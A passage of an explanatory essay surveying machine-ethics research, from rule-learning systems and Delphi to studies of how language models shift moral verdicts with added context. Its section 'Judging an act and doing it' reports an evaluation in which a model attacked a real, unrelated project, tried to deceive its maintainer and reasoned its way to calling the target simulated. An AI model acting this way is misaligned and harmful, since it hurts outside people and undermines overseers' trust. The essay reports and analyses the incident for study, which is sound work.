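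Reversing the signs turns each right choice into a wrong one, which gives (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). GenEth looks for a principle that accepts both right choices and rejects both wrong ones, using inductive logic programming, a method of finding logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. Let L be the difference on staying in lane and A the difference on autonomy. The search goes as follows:

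1. Start with a principle that accepts every choice.
2. To reject the wrong choice in the first case, require A ≥ −1.
3. The second case breaks this rule, because the right choice has A = −2 and the wrong one has A = 2.
4. Require L ≥ −1 as well. The rule now rejects both wrong choices, but it still rejects the right choice in the second case.
5. Add an alternative that accepts this remaining choice: L ≥ 1.

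Under the resulting rule, an action is preferable if L ≥ −1 and A ≥ −1, or if L ≥ 1. Roughly, the car should leave the driver alone unless taking over would keep it in its lane.

Four more cases introduce speeding and danger to people, and the final principle has five alternative clauses. One favours keeping to the speed limit unless that would increase the risk of harm too much. GenEth can therefore represent some interactions between duties. Anderson and Anderson chose this method partly because they had proved earlier that fixed weights weren't enough.

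The speeding clause reflects two cases. The car should take over from a driver who is going much too fast for no apparent reason, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The ethicist had already scored the hospital trip +1 for preventing harm, so GenEth didn't learn from the cases that the hospital mattered. Assigning that score is most of the moral reasoning. A nurse who is speeding because she is late for her shift is also driving to a hospital, and somebody would have to decide that her trip deserves a different score.

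The ethicist doesn't need to list every feature at the start. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature or use a finer scale. This is a good way to find missing features, but it works only when cases happen to conflict.

The six-case principle also fails in a situation that Anderson and Anderson don't discuss. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car would stay in the lane and hit the child if it took control. Taking control satisfies one clause of the principle because it does better on staying in lane, while leaving the driver in control satisfies another because it does better on preventing harm. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, which is how GenEth represents two equally good actions. None of the six cases involved a conflict between these duties. Anderson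 and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle, and this one would, but only if someone thought to include it.

To test the program GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Their answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 85%. The result is weak evidence of how GenEth handles new cases, because it had trained on about 60% of the questions. Only two of the eight driving questions were new.

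### Norms with a context attached

GenEth includes the circumstances of a case in its scores. Another approach is to store them separately. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle proposed a formal way for robots to represent norms that hold only in particular contexts. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) built a system that learns such norms from plain English sentences.

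Their system stores each norm as a frame with four slots, for the behaviour, the context, how permissible the behaviour is, and how common it is. The last two are separate because people often do what they think they shouldn't. From "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", the system learns that stealing is impermissible and that it sometimes happens.

People often give conflicting advice, so the system has to combine it. In Olson and Forbus's example, a bus driver says you may eat on the bus, two friends say you shouldn't, a stranger says you should, and a sign says you can. The system treats "may" and "can" as meaning that eating is optional. It treats no source as fully reliable, so for each statement it puts a weight of 0.9 on one answer and leaves 0.1 uncommitted.

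A combination supports an answer when at least one statement for that answer is right and all the statements against it count for nothing. "Optional" has two statements for it and three against, so its support is (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1³ = 0.00099. "Impermissible" has the same support, and "obligatory" has 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009. Another 0.00001 is not committed to any answer. The system discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest, which gives "optional" and "impermissible" about 48% each and "obligatory" about 4%.

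The system has learned that opinion is divided, but perhaps nobody disagreed. The friends may have been thinking of hot, smelly food on a crowded bus, and the driver of a sandwich on an empty one. The context slot holds only "bus", so the system can't tell a difference in circumstances from a difference of opinion.

Olson and Forbus taught the system 100 sentences and then asked it 94 questions about them, and it answered every question correctly. This shows that it can extract and store what people tell it, but not that it can extend a norm to a new place. The contexts in these tests were mostly simple locations such as kitchens and funerals. A later paper, *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2022), says that generalising a norm against smoking from houses to coffee shops "remains future work". A system like this needs someone to tell it about every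 kind of place, or why smoking indoors is bad.

### Large collections of verdicts

From about 2020, researchers tried giving a language model a huge number of short cases and letting it find the relevant features itself. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples with sections on justice, duties, virtues, utilitarian comparisons and everyday moral judgment. Most of the contributors were paid crowdworkers, and the collection excludes cases on which they disagreed.

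Some parts of ETHICS use contrasting cases. In one set, a volunteer at a homeless shelter stops giving a woman extra food. This is reasonable if she has been reselling the food at high prices, but not if the volunteer stops because she said she was pregnant. A model gets credit only if it judges every version correctly, so it can't succeed by learning that withholding food is usually wrong. The best model in the original tests averaged about 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one built from cases that other models had misjudged.

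Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) made a more ambitious attempt with Delphi, which they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They started from a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained to answer common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. They assembled the Norm Bank from five existing datasets, including part of ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, a collection of rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about real-life situations.

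On held-out examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Its verdicts changed with small additions to a description. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It called mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay for someone living in the middle of nowhere.

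These examples are impressive for 2021 because they show that a model can learn defeaters from judged cases without anyone listing them in advance, which GenEth couldn't do. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence, since the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that AI systems needed explicit moral teaching, because GPT-3 did badly despite being trained on so much of the web. That conclusion has not held up well. If current models are as good at moral reasoning as Lazar thinks, they became so without learning morality mainly from a textbook like Delphi's.

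Delphi's failures often involved context it mishandled or lacked. It could accept being in a hurry as an excuse for running a red light, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. After the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and the website soon added a disclaimer.

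Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for your children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. The article suggests that these opinions favour the rich. The question also leaves out whether the family can pay its rent, and whether $15,000 is too much depends on that. A sensible person would ask, but Delphi was built to give a verdict on whatever someone typed.

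### What Delphi's verdicts mean

Critics also questioned whether predicting people's verdicts amounts to learning morality. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) summarises one such criticism, which Zeerak Talat and co-authors made in 2022, as saying that Delphi's makers were aiming at normative ethics, the study of what is right, but used a method suited to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right.

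Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is a descriptive model. They appeal to a 1951 paper by John Rawls that proposed working upwards from people's judgments about particular cases. Rawls later added that general theory should sometimes correct those judgments, and the researchers present Delphi as a first step that still needs such correction. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) state more explicitly that the system predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States and has limited cultural awareness.

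This answers part of the objection, since predicting opinions is fine if everyone knows the system does this. But the 2021 paper also called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook", and Delphi's answers were phrased as "It's wrong", not "Most Americans would say it's wrong".

The appeal to Rawls is also weaker than it looks. His 1951 procedure used only the judgments of competent judges who had first inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. A crowdworker reading a one-line description can do neither. By Rawls's standard, many of the Norm Bank's verdicts are flawed because the people who gave them knew too little about the case, not because they were ordinary people.

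In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) objects that a system that learns its norms only from data is right only by luck, because with bad data it would have learned the opposite norms with equal confidence. Olson and Forbus tested this by training their own norm learner on an "Inverted World", in which people say that hitting others and eating with your fingers are both obligatory. The learner then got all 34 moral test cases wrong.

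The researchers then gave the system five moral axioms, such as that harming an agent is impermissible. From this axiom, the system can conclude that kicking a dog is impermissible, because a dog is an agent and kicking an agent harms it. Its conclusions from the axioms override what people tell it. With the axioms, it judged 28 of the 34 moral cases correctly. It also adopted 74 of the Inverted World's 75 harmless conventions, so the axioms hardly interfered with learning local customs.

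The system was right on all 27 cases that involved a prohibition, but on only one of the seven that involved a duty to help. Olson and Forbus explain that a duty to help requires judgment about when people need help and how much to give.

The prohibitions were easier partly because the system assumes that they hold in every more specific context. A holist would deny this. Surgeons, for example, harm patients by cutting them, so the system could conclude that an operation is both required and forbidden. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions as a way of identifying moral dilemmas, but most operations aren't dilemmas. The surgeon's purpose and the patient's consent make the cut permissible, and the system's assumption doesn't account for either.

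The experiment shows that principles can protect a learner from bad examples. Because people wrote the axioms, it isn't evidence that examples can teach principles. Olson acknowledges a related worry that hand-written axioms may just be testimony from people the system trusts more.

### Generating the missing context

If short examples leave out context, a developer could try to add it. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for this purpose called δ-Rules-of-Thumb. It pairs ordinary actions with circumstances that make them more or less acceptable, and gives a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, where it is likely to burn out of control.

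The dataset covers 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101. Its 1.2 million entries consist of about 578,000 contexts and the same number of reasons. Writing all of this by hand would have been very expensive, so Rao and colleagues used language models:

1. They asked GPT-3 for contexts that would make 60,000 actions better or worse, with reasons. This gave them 212,000 contexts, but only about half were any good.
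2. Crowdworkers rated a sample, and Rao and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to imitate the ratings. The critic cut the set to 85,000.
3. They trained a much smaller model on the surviving examples and had it write new contexts for other actions.
4. The critic removed bad contexts again, and another model removed near-duplicates by checking whether two contexts implied each other.
5. They trained the small model on what was left, repeated the process, and used a stricter cut-off for the final dataset.

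Human raters who checked 1,000 samples judged 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the reasons to be good. The small model also outperformed its teacher, GPT-3. When each model gave its single best context for an action, raters accepted 71% of the small model's contexts and 56% of GPT-3's. The critic's scores showed a larger gap, 86% to 53%, and put the small model ahead of GPT-4, at 77%. The human ratings are more reliable because the critic had selected the small model's training data, so it was partly scoring its own selections.

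These results show that the model improved at identifying circumstances that would matter, but not that it improved at judging cases. The skill is still useful because it resembles the checklist that Dancy thinks people build from imaginary cases. For example, a system that has learned that fires are worse in dry grass has a reason to check where a fire is.

But the dataset supplies plausible contexts for the original verdicts and doesn't recover the ones the crowdworkers had in mind. A crowdworker who wrote that it is dangerous to set a fire may have been picturing a child with matches or a camper in August. If her verdict depended on something unusual, a model that generates plausible contexts will probably miss it.

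### The pragmatic dilemma

Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in how language models learn meaning, not just in the data. The models learn what a word means from the words that appear around it, an approach linguists call distributional semantics, so they treat sentences with similar wording and topics as similar. But the moral point of a sentence often depends on what it leaves unsaid, such as social expectations and likely consequences, which belong to pragmatics. Liu and colleagues call the gap between distributional semantics and pragmatics the pragmatic dilemma.

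Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few types, such as care, fairness and authority. One dataset that uses these types labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as authority, though nothing in the wording connects them.

They first trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to assign such labels. It did much better on its training examples than on new ones. Extra training data barely helped, whereas on a comparison task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it brought accuracy close to 100%.

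The researchers then fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to give moral verdicts, and tested them on new cases. For each test case, they took a sample of training cases and ranked them by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched its representation of the test case, giving more weight to examples the model had learned well. They then measured how likely the model was to give the test case the same verdict as each training case. In at least 97% of test cases, the model was more likely, on average, to match the verdicts of the more similar half of the sample than those of the less similar half.

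Training the models to name the moral foundation before the verdict improved their answers. On one dataset, a score for word overlap with the reference answers doubled from 0.23 to 0.46. But the most helpful training cases were mostly no more likely than before to share the test case's moral foundation. Liu and colleagues infer that the models were still matching surface meaning, and that this is the main obstacle to acquiring moral reasoning.

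Relying on similar examples isn't a flaw in itself, since Dancy thinks people do it too. It matters which similarities the model uses, but the experiments' method of testing this is doubtful. Even in the film reviews, which the models handled well, only about half of the most helpful training examples had the same label as the test example. The same pattern in another task therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to understand that task.

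A model could also judge cases correctly without being able to sort them by moral foundation. Many people would call it unkind to throw a child out of his own birthday party, and they would not think of authority at all. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning modest models on short cases does little to help them with cases that look unfamiliar. The results are much weaker evidence about frontier models, whose training data contains far more of what people usually leave unsaid.

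A group with some of the same members later proposed writing out the unsaid steps as a remedy. In *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used conversations in which a chatbot replies to someone and annotators agree or disagree with the reply. In one conversation, someone asks why some fat people have hard stomachs and others soft ones, and the chatbot replies that some people are built that way. On its own, the reply could be an insult or an excuse, but in answer to that question it means only that bodies vary naturally.

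The researchers used a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate a step-by-step explanation of each conversation, covering what the reply implied in context and how that upheld or violated the relevant moral foundations. They then fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on these explanations. The models chose the right verdict out of three (agree, neutral or disagree) 64% to 68% of the time. When they also had to identify the moral foundations themselves, as they would in practice, accuracy was 60% to 62%.

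Models without the explanations scored between 8% and 50%. Nine of these twelve results were below the 33% expected from random guessing, so the comparison models probably had some problem besides a lack of moral insight, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. DeepSeek's model also had the right verdict before it wrote each explanation, so some explanations may be rationalisations. Still, an accuracy of about 60% from such small models suggests that stating the implied facts helps. If so, the apparent limit on learning from examples is partly due to examples that leave relevant facts unstated.

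### Keeping cases as cases

All of these systems are designed to generalize from their cases and then apply the result. Casuistry, an old approach to practical ethics, instead compares a new case directly with settled ones. Anderson and Anderson mention a program by Bruce McLaren that takes a similar approach. Given a new problem in engineering ethics, it finds the stored cases and principles that are likely to be relevant and leaves the verdict to people.

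Common-law courts have a more disciplined version of this practice. A court must follow earlier decisions, but it can distinguish a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. Horty, who developed the theory of defaults, has also modelled how precedents constrain later courts. In his model, a case consists of the factors on each side, the outcome, and the reason the court gave. The decision establishes that this reason outweighs the opposing factors in the case. Later courts may decide however they like as long as they don't contradict the priorities that earlier cases set.

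Suppose a court hears a dispute about a borrowed book. The borrower's promise to return it counts in favour of giving it back. The facts that the lender stole it and is of unsound mind count against. The court rules that the borrower should keep the book, because the lender stole it. That makes theft a stronger consideration than the promise, with the following results for later cases:

| Later case | What the court may do |
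|---|---|
| A promise, and a sane lender who stole the book | It must rule against returning the book, since theft outweighs the promise |
| A promise, a lender who stole the book, and the lender's urgent need for it | It may rule either way, since no earlier case weighed theft against a promise and a need together |

The stated reason matters because, without it, the first court's decision would show only that theft and madness together outweigh a promise. It would not settle the case of the sane thief.

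This method suits someone who suspects that the list of exceptions has no end. Nobody has to finish a principle before using it, because each court deals with new circumstances as they arise. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Ilaria Canavotto and Horty propose using the model to give machines normative knowledge. One of their examples is a robot that looks after children. Different people could add to its knowledge one decision at a time, as long as each decision fits the earlier ones.

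Even with precedents, somebody must choose the factors that describe each case and decide which side each factor favours. In the basic model, a factor always favours the same side, an assumption Dancy rejects. The model could handle a joke's funniness at a dinner, but would need a separate factor for funniness at a funeral.

Missing context can also do more damage here than in a large dataset, because one incomplete record can bind every later decision. Suppose a borrower has promised to return a book that the lender stole from a library, and a court orders the borrower to return it because the lender is on the way to give it back to the library. If the record mentions only the promise and the theft, it will establish that a promise outweighs a theft, and later courts will have to order borrowers to keep their promises to return stolen goods to thieves.

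In *Case Repositories* (2023), Kevin Feng and co-authors propose a way to make the records fuller. They start with questions that people might ask an AI system in a field such as law. Experts in the field identify the details on which a good answer depends. A language model varies those details to create new cases, and members of the public judge and improve them. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether to stop paying rent, for instance, the experts might want to know where the tenant lives and whether the landlord has ignored requests for repairs. The repository would then contain versions of the question that differ in those details.

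In this process, people who know the field choose which contrasts the cases should cover. This is more promising than asking a model to imagine what might matter, though it costs more. The 2023 paper describes how to build a repository and how an AI system might use the cases as precedents, but doesn't test whether using them this way leads to better answers. The system would also have to ask the tenant about the repairs to find out which version of the case it was facing before looking for a precedent.

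## Whether language models change their moral judgments with context as people do

People easily make exceptions to moral rules, even in situations nobody has told them about. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models make the same exceptions. Their paper *When to Make Exceptions* introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short stories in which someone might break one of three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. They asked US residents whether breaking the rule was acceptable in each story, and counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the usual human answer.

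Only 5% of people would let someone skip to the front of a line because their flight leaves in three hours, but 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order first. Almost nobody thinks it is acceptable for a man to break all his neighbour's windows because a stranger offers him $100, but 87% think it is acceptable for him to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger will otherwise kill the man's son.

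Jin and colleagues invented a rule against cannonballs at a camp pool so that a model couldn't just repeat what people usually say about the rule. In some stories the camp has the rule because splashing would ruin the children's art, and in others because noise would distract them. One girl is so small that she never makes a loud noise, though she still makes a big splash. When the rule protects the art, only 32% of people would let her jump. If the rule were meant to limit noise, her size would be a good reason for an exception. A model has to consider the rule's purpose to judge both versions correctly.

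The models of 2022 did badly. People said no to 61% of the stories, so a program that always said no would have scored 61%. Delphi also scored 61%, and almost all its mistakes came from upholding a rule that people would have relaxed. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 64%. In 79% of its explanations, it cited the rule without mentioning the new circumstances.

Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions before giving its verdict, such as what the rule is for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the model became much less rigid. Nearly all the improvement was on queues. On weighted F1, a score out of 100 that gives little credit for always choosing the same answer, the model went from 42 to 62 on queues, from 50 to 54 on the pool and from 70 to 71 on property. The questions came from the researchers' theory of how people judge exceptions, so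 they supplied the idea that a rule's purpose matters.

InstructGPT is several generations old, and later models are less rigid. They change their moral judgments when someone adds context, though not always in the way people do.

### Measuring the shift

The most detailed evidence comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started from an existing collection of hard dilemmas, each with one option that breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They used a language model to write versions with extra context, checked these by hand, and kept 302 base dilemmas. The context was of three kinds:

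- Consequentialist context spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, as in "to prevent greater loss of life".
- Emotional context describes the suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams.
- Relational context turns strangers into people close to the one deciding, such as "your family".

Let p(x) be the probability that a model chooses the rule-breaking option in a base dilemma x, and let v(x) be the same dilemma with context added. The shift is:

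shift = p(v(x)) − p(x)

Sauter and Schirmer estimated each probability from 60 answers, using three ways of asking the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. If a model chose to kill the leader in 12 of 60 answers at first, and in 18 when the hostages were its family, the estimated probability would rise by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. The model would still usually refuse, so its judgment can shift without reversing.

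Of the 22 models tested, 19 mostly kept to the rules in the base dilemmas, and newer models tended to be stricter. Added context moved nearly all of the models towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones, so strictness in the base dilemmas was no sign that a model would resist added context. Newer open models, whose weights anyone can download, shifted more than older ones, while newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less.

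Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted their judgments about as much as the models did, but different types of context affected them most. Relational context had the largest effect on people (12.2 points), followed by emotional (10.5) and consequentialist (8.3). On average, consequentialist context had the largest effect on the models, followed by emotional and then relational. Some models were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded more to emotional and relational context.

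The order of the human results is tentative. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version if the versions were equally common. The gap between 12.2 and 8.3 points could easily change with another 20 dilemmas.

### Why agreement on plain cases isn't enough

A model that agrees with people about plain cases may still disagree with them about how context matters. For example, two people may both refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger, while only one would do it for her own child. Their verdicts on the plain case are identical, so they give no information about this difference. In the notation above, matching p(x) places almost no limit on p(v(x)).

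Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the two kinds of agreement go together. For the base dilemmas, they sorted answers into three bands (keeps the rule, ambiguous, breaks the rule) and counted how often a model and the people surveyed fell into the same band. To compare the effects of context, they calculated a rank correlation between the model's shifts and people's. A correlation of 1 means context moved the model most in the same dilemmas where it moved people most, and 0 means there was no such relationship. The table gives their results for the best-matching model from each of six providers.

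| Model | Agreement on base dilemmas | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small and fairly old model, agreed least with people on the base dilemmas but best matched their consequentialist and emotional shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half the base dilemmas, but its relational shifts were almost unrelated to people's.

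Most of these correlations could be due to chance. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 18 in the table do. A larger survey might rank the models differently. Still, the data give developers no reason to assume that a model that judges plain cases well has also learned which exceptions people make, and the medicine example shows why it might not have.

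### Learning contexts from people's verdicts

Another approach is to collect verdicts on the same act in many settings and let a program work out which settings matter. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a system called COMETH that does this. They wrote 50 short scenarios for each of six acts, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. They then asked 101 people to respond to scenarios with blame, support or neither. COMETH processes the results as follows:

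1. A language model reduces each scenario to its basic act, and the system groups scenarios that share an act.
2. Within each act, the system sorts scenarios into "moral contexts" according to how people's responses were divided.
3. A language model lists descriptive features that the scenarios in one context share and those in other contexts lack.
4. The system learns a weight for each feature, and uses the weights to assign a scenario to a context and predict the most common response.

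In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. Of those who judged it, 17.6% blamed the farmer, 23.5% were neutral and 58.8% supported him. The context it joined had average shares of 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%. To compare two sets of shares, p and q, COMETH uses a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

For the farmer, D is about 0.06, below the system's limit of 0.12, so the scenario fits the context. But the farmer's percentages match 3, 4 and 10 people out of 17. If two of the ten supporters had blamed him instead, D would have been about 0.19, and the scenario would not have fit.

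COMETH's predictions matched the majority response about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that Morlat and colleagues asked directly. This is a weak baseline, because random guessing among three responses would be right about 33% of the time. The language models were also fairly small open ones, with 7 to 80 billion parameters.

COMETH's design also bears on McDowell's suggestion that cruel acts may share no descriptive pattern. It groups acts purely by how people react to them, then searches each group for shared descriptive features. Its partial success suggests that some pattern exists, at least within a single kind of act, though the remaining 40% leaves much room for McDowell's doubts.

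The groups also may not correspond to people's reasons. People might be equally divided about a farmer who shoots a trespasser and a guard who shoots a fleeing prisoner, but for unrelated reasons, and COMETH would put both in the same context. The features can be unreliable too. COMETH recorded "armed attacker" as a feature of the farmer's case, although the trespasser isn't described as armed. The phrase may refer to the farmer, or the language model may have invented a detail that would excuse him.

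### Sensitivity and suggestibility

A model that changes its moral judgment when someone adds context may be responding to a morally relevant fact or may just be suggestible, and the size of the change doesn't show which.

Of the three kinds of context in Sauter and Schirmer's study, consequentialist context shifted the models' judgments most. If it is already clear from a dilemma that killing the gang's leader is the only way to save the hostages, adding that it would prevent greater loss of life provides little or no new information. A careful judge would have taken the benefit into account from the start. A shift is reasonable if the original dilemma left the benefit vague, because the addition then supplies a missing fact.

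Screams may be evidence of how badly the hostages are suffering, or they may only make the description more vivid. Many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian would count everyone equally. We therefore can't treat people's 12-point shift as correct without further argument, since people may be too partial to their relatives.

All three kinds of context also favor breaking the rule, so a model that became more permissive whenever a description got longer would show positive shifts on all of them. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes. If a model's rate of rule-breaking rose by 10 points when the hostages were its family and by 8 points when they were left-handed, kinship could explain only about 2 of the 10 points. It would also help to add facts that count against breaking the rule, such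 as that the police are about to free the hostages anyway, and check that the model's rate falls.

Irrelevant changes can affect models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. Sauter and Schirmer reduced this problem by averaging over several formats, but this doesn't remove the effect of irrelevant details within the story.

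Irrelevant details seem to make moral reasoning harder for language models. Kilov and colleagues found that models generally reasoned better than non-expert humans about standard ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant features were embedded among irrelevant details.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. This doesn't require knowing the right verdict, since people who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that the patient's name is irrelevant. But a model that ignored everything would pass perfectly, and InstructGPT was very stable when it upheld nearly every rule in MoralExceptQA. A good test would therefore also need relevant changes, and people disagree about which changes are relevant.

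According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons) in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model is only imitating moral reasoning. UAB, the university of co-author Josh May, gives the example of a model allocating organ transplants. Someone about to use a model this way needs to know whether its answers will still be good when the cases change.

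Haas and colleagues identify two further obstacles. Moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations at once, so varying one at a time can miss how they interact. A model used around the world will also have users with different moral views, so there may be no single correct amount of sensitivity to family ties. They recommend combining tests designed to expose a model's failures with tests that look for positive signs of competence.

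If developers did know how much a kind of context should matter, they might be able to adjust a model to match. Sauter and Schirmer tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for dilemmas with and without added context. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the context had changed the model's answers. Subtracting this average while the model answered new dilemmas removed the context's effect on its answers, and adding it increased the effect. Scores on tests of other abilities fell by 1 to 3 points.

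This lets developers adjust how strongly each kind of context affects a model's judgments, but the same setting applies to every case. Family ties should probably affect whether someone breaks a promise to a colleague in order to visit a sick parent, but they shouldn't affect the sentence a judge gives to a cousin.

### Judging an act and doing it

These studies all ask models for verdicts, but a model that judges well may still act badly. An incident in July 2026 provided unusually direct evidence of this. During a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real, unrelated software project and deceive its maintainer.

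AISI published its findings that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

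With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition thus affected its conduct far more than the facts that made the attack wrong.

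Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

This may be because the models often failed to consider the harm until someone raised it. In runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. A direct question about harm points the model to the morally relevant feature, much as a tidy vignette does, but a model working on a long technical task has to notice that feature unprompted.

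But Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about the facts, often concluding without good grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI was playing the maintainer because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task. A model that reasons this way could sincerely apply the principle "don't attack real people" and still attack one, because it has misjudged the context.

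Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, further training on moral verdicts might do little to improve its conduct, and developers would need to train conduct more directly. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had no access to the details of the training. Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, where simulated targets are common and a model has some reason to expect them.

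In a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs, while the later models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3% and 0%. Newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they might be in an alignment test. If they held back for that reason, they were responding to the possibility of a test, which has no bearing on whether an attack is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the drop in attempted attacks was due to this.

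## Learning from comparisons between options

Training a model on moral verdicts may do little to improve its behavior, so developers also train it on comparisons between answers. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write a good one. But a comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not how strongly, why, or whether both answers were bad.

### How comparisons become scores

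A reward model turns these records into scores. It is usually a language model that reads a request and an answer and outputs a number, s. Developers generally connect the scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a person prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

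The developers then have the main model answer many requests. The reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The main model has no access to the comparisons, so it cannot correct a score that misrepresents them.

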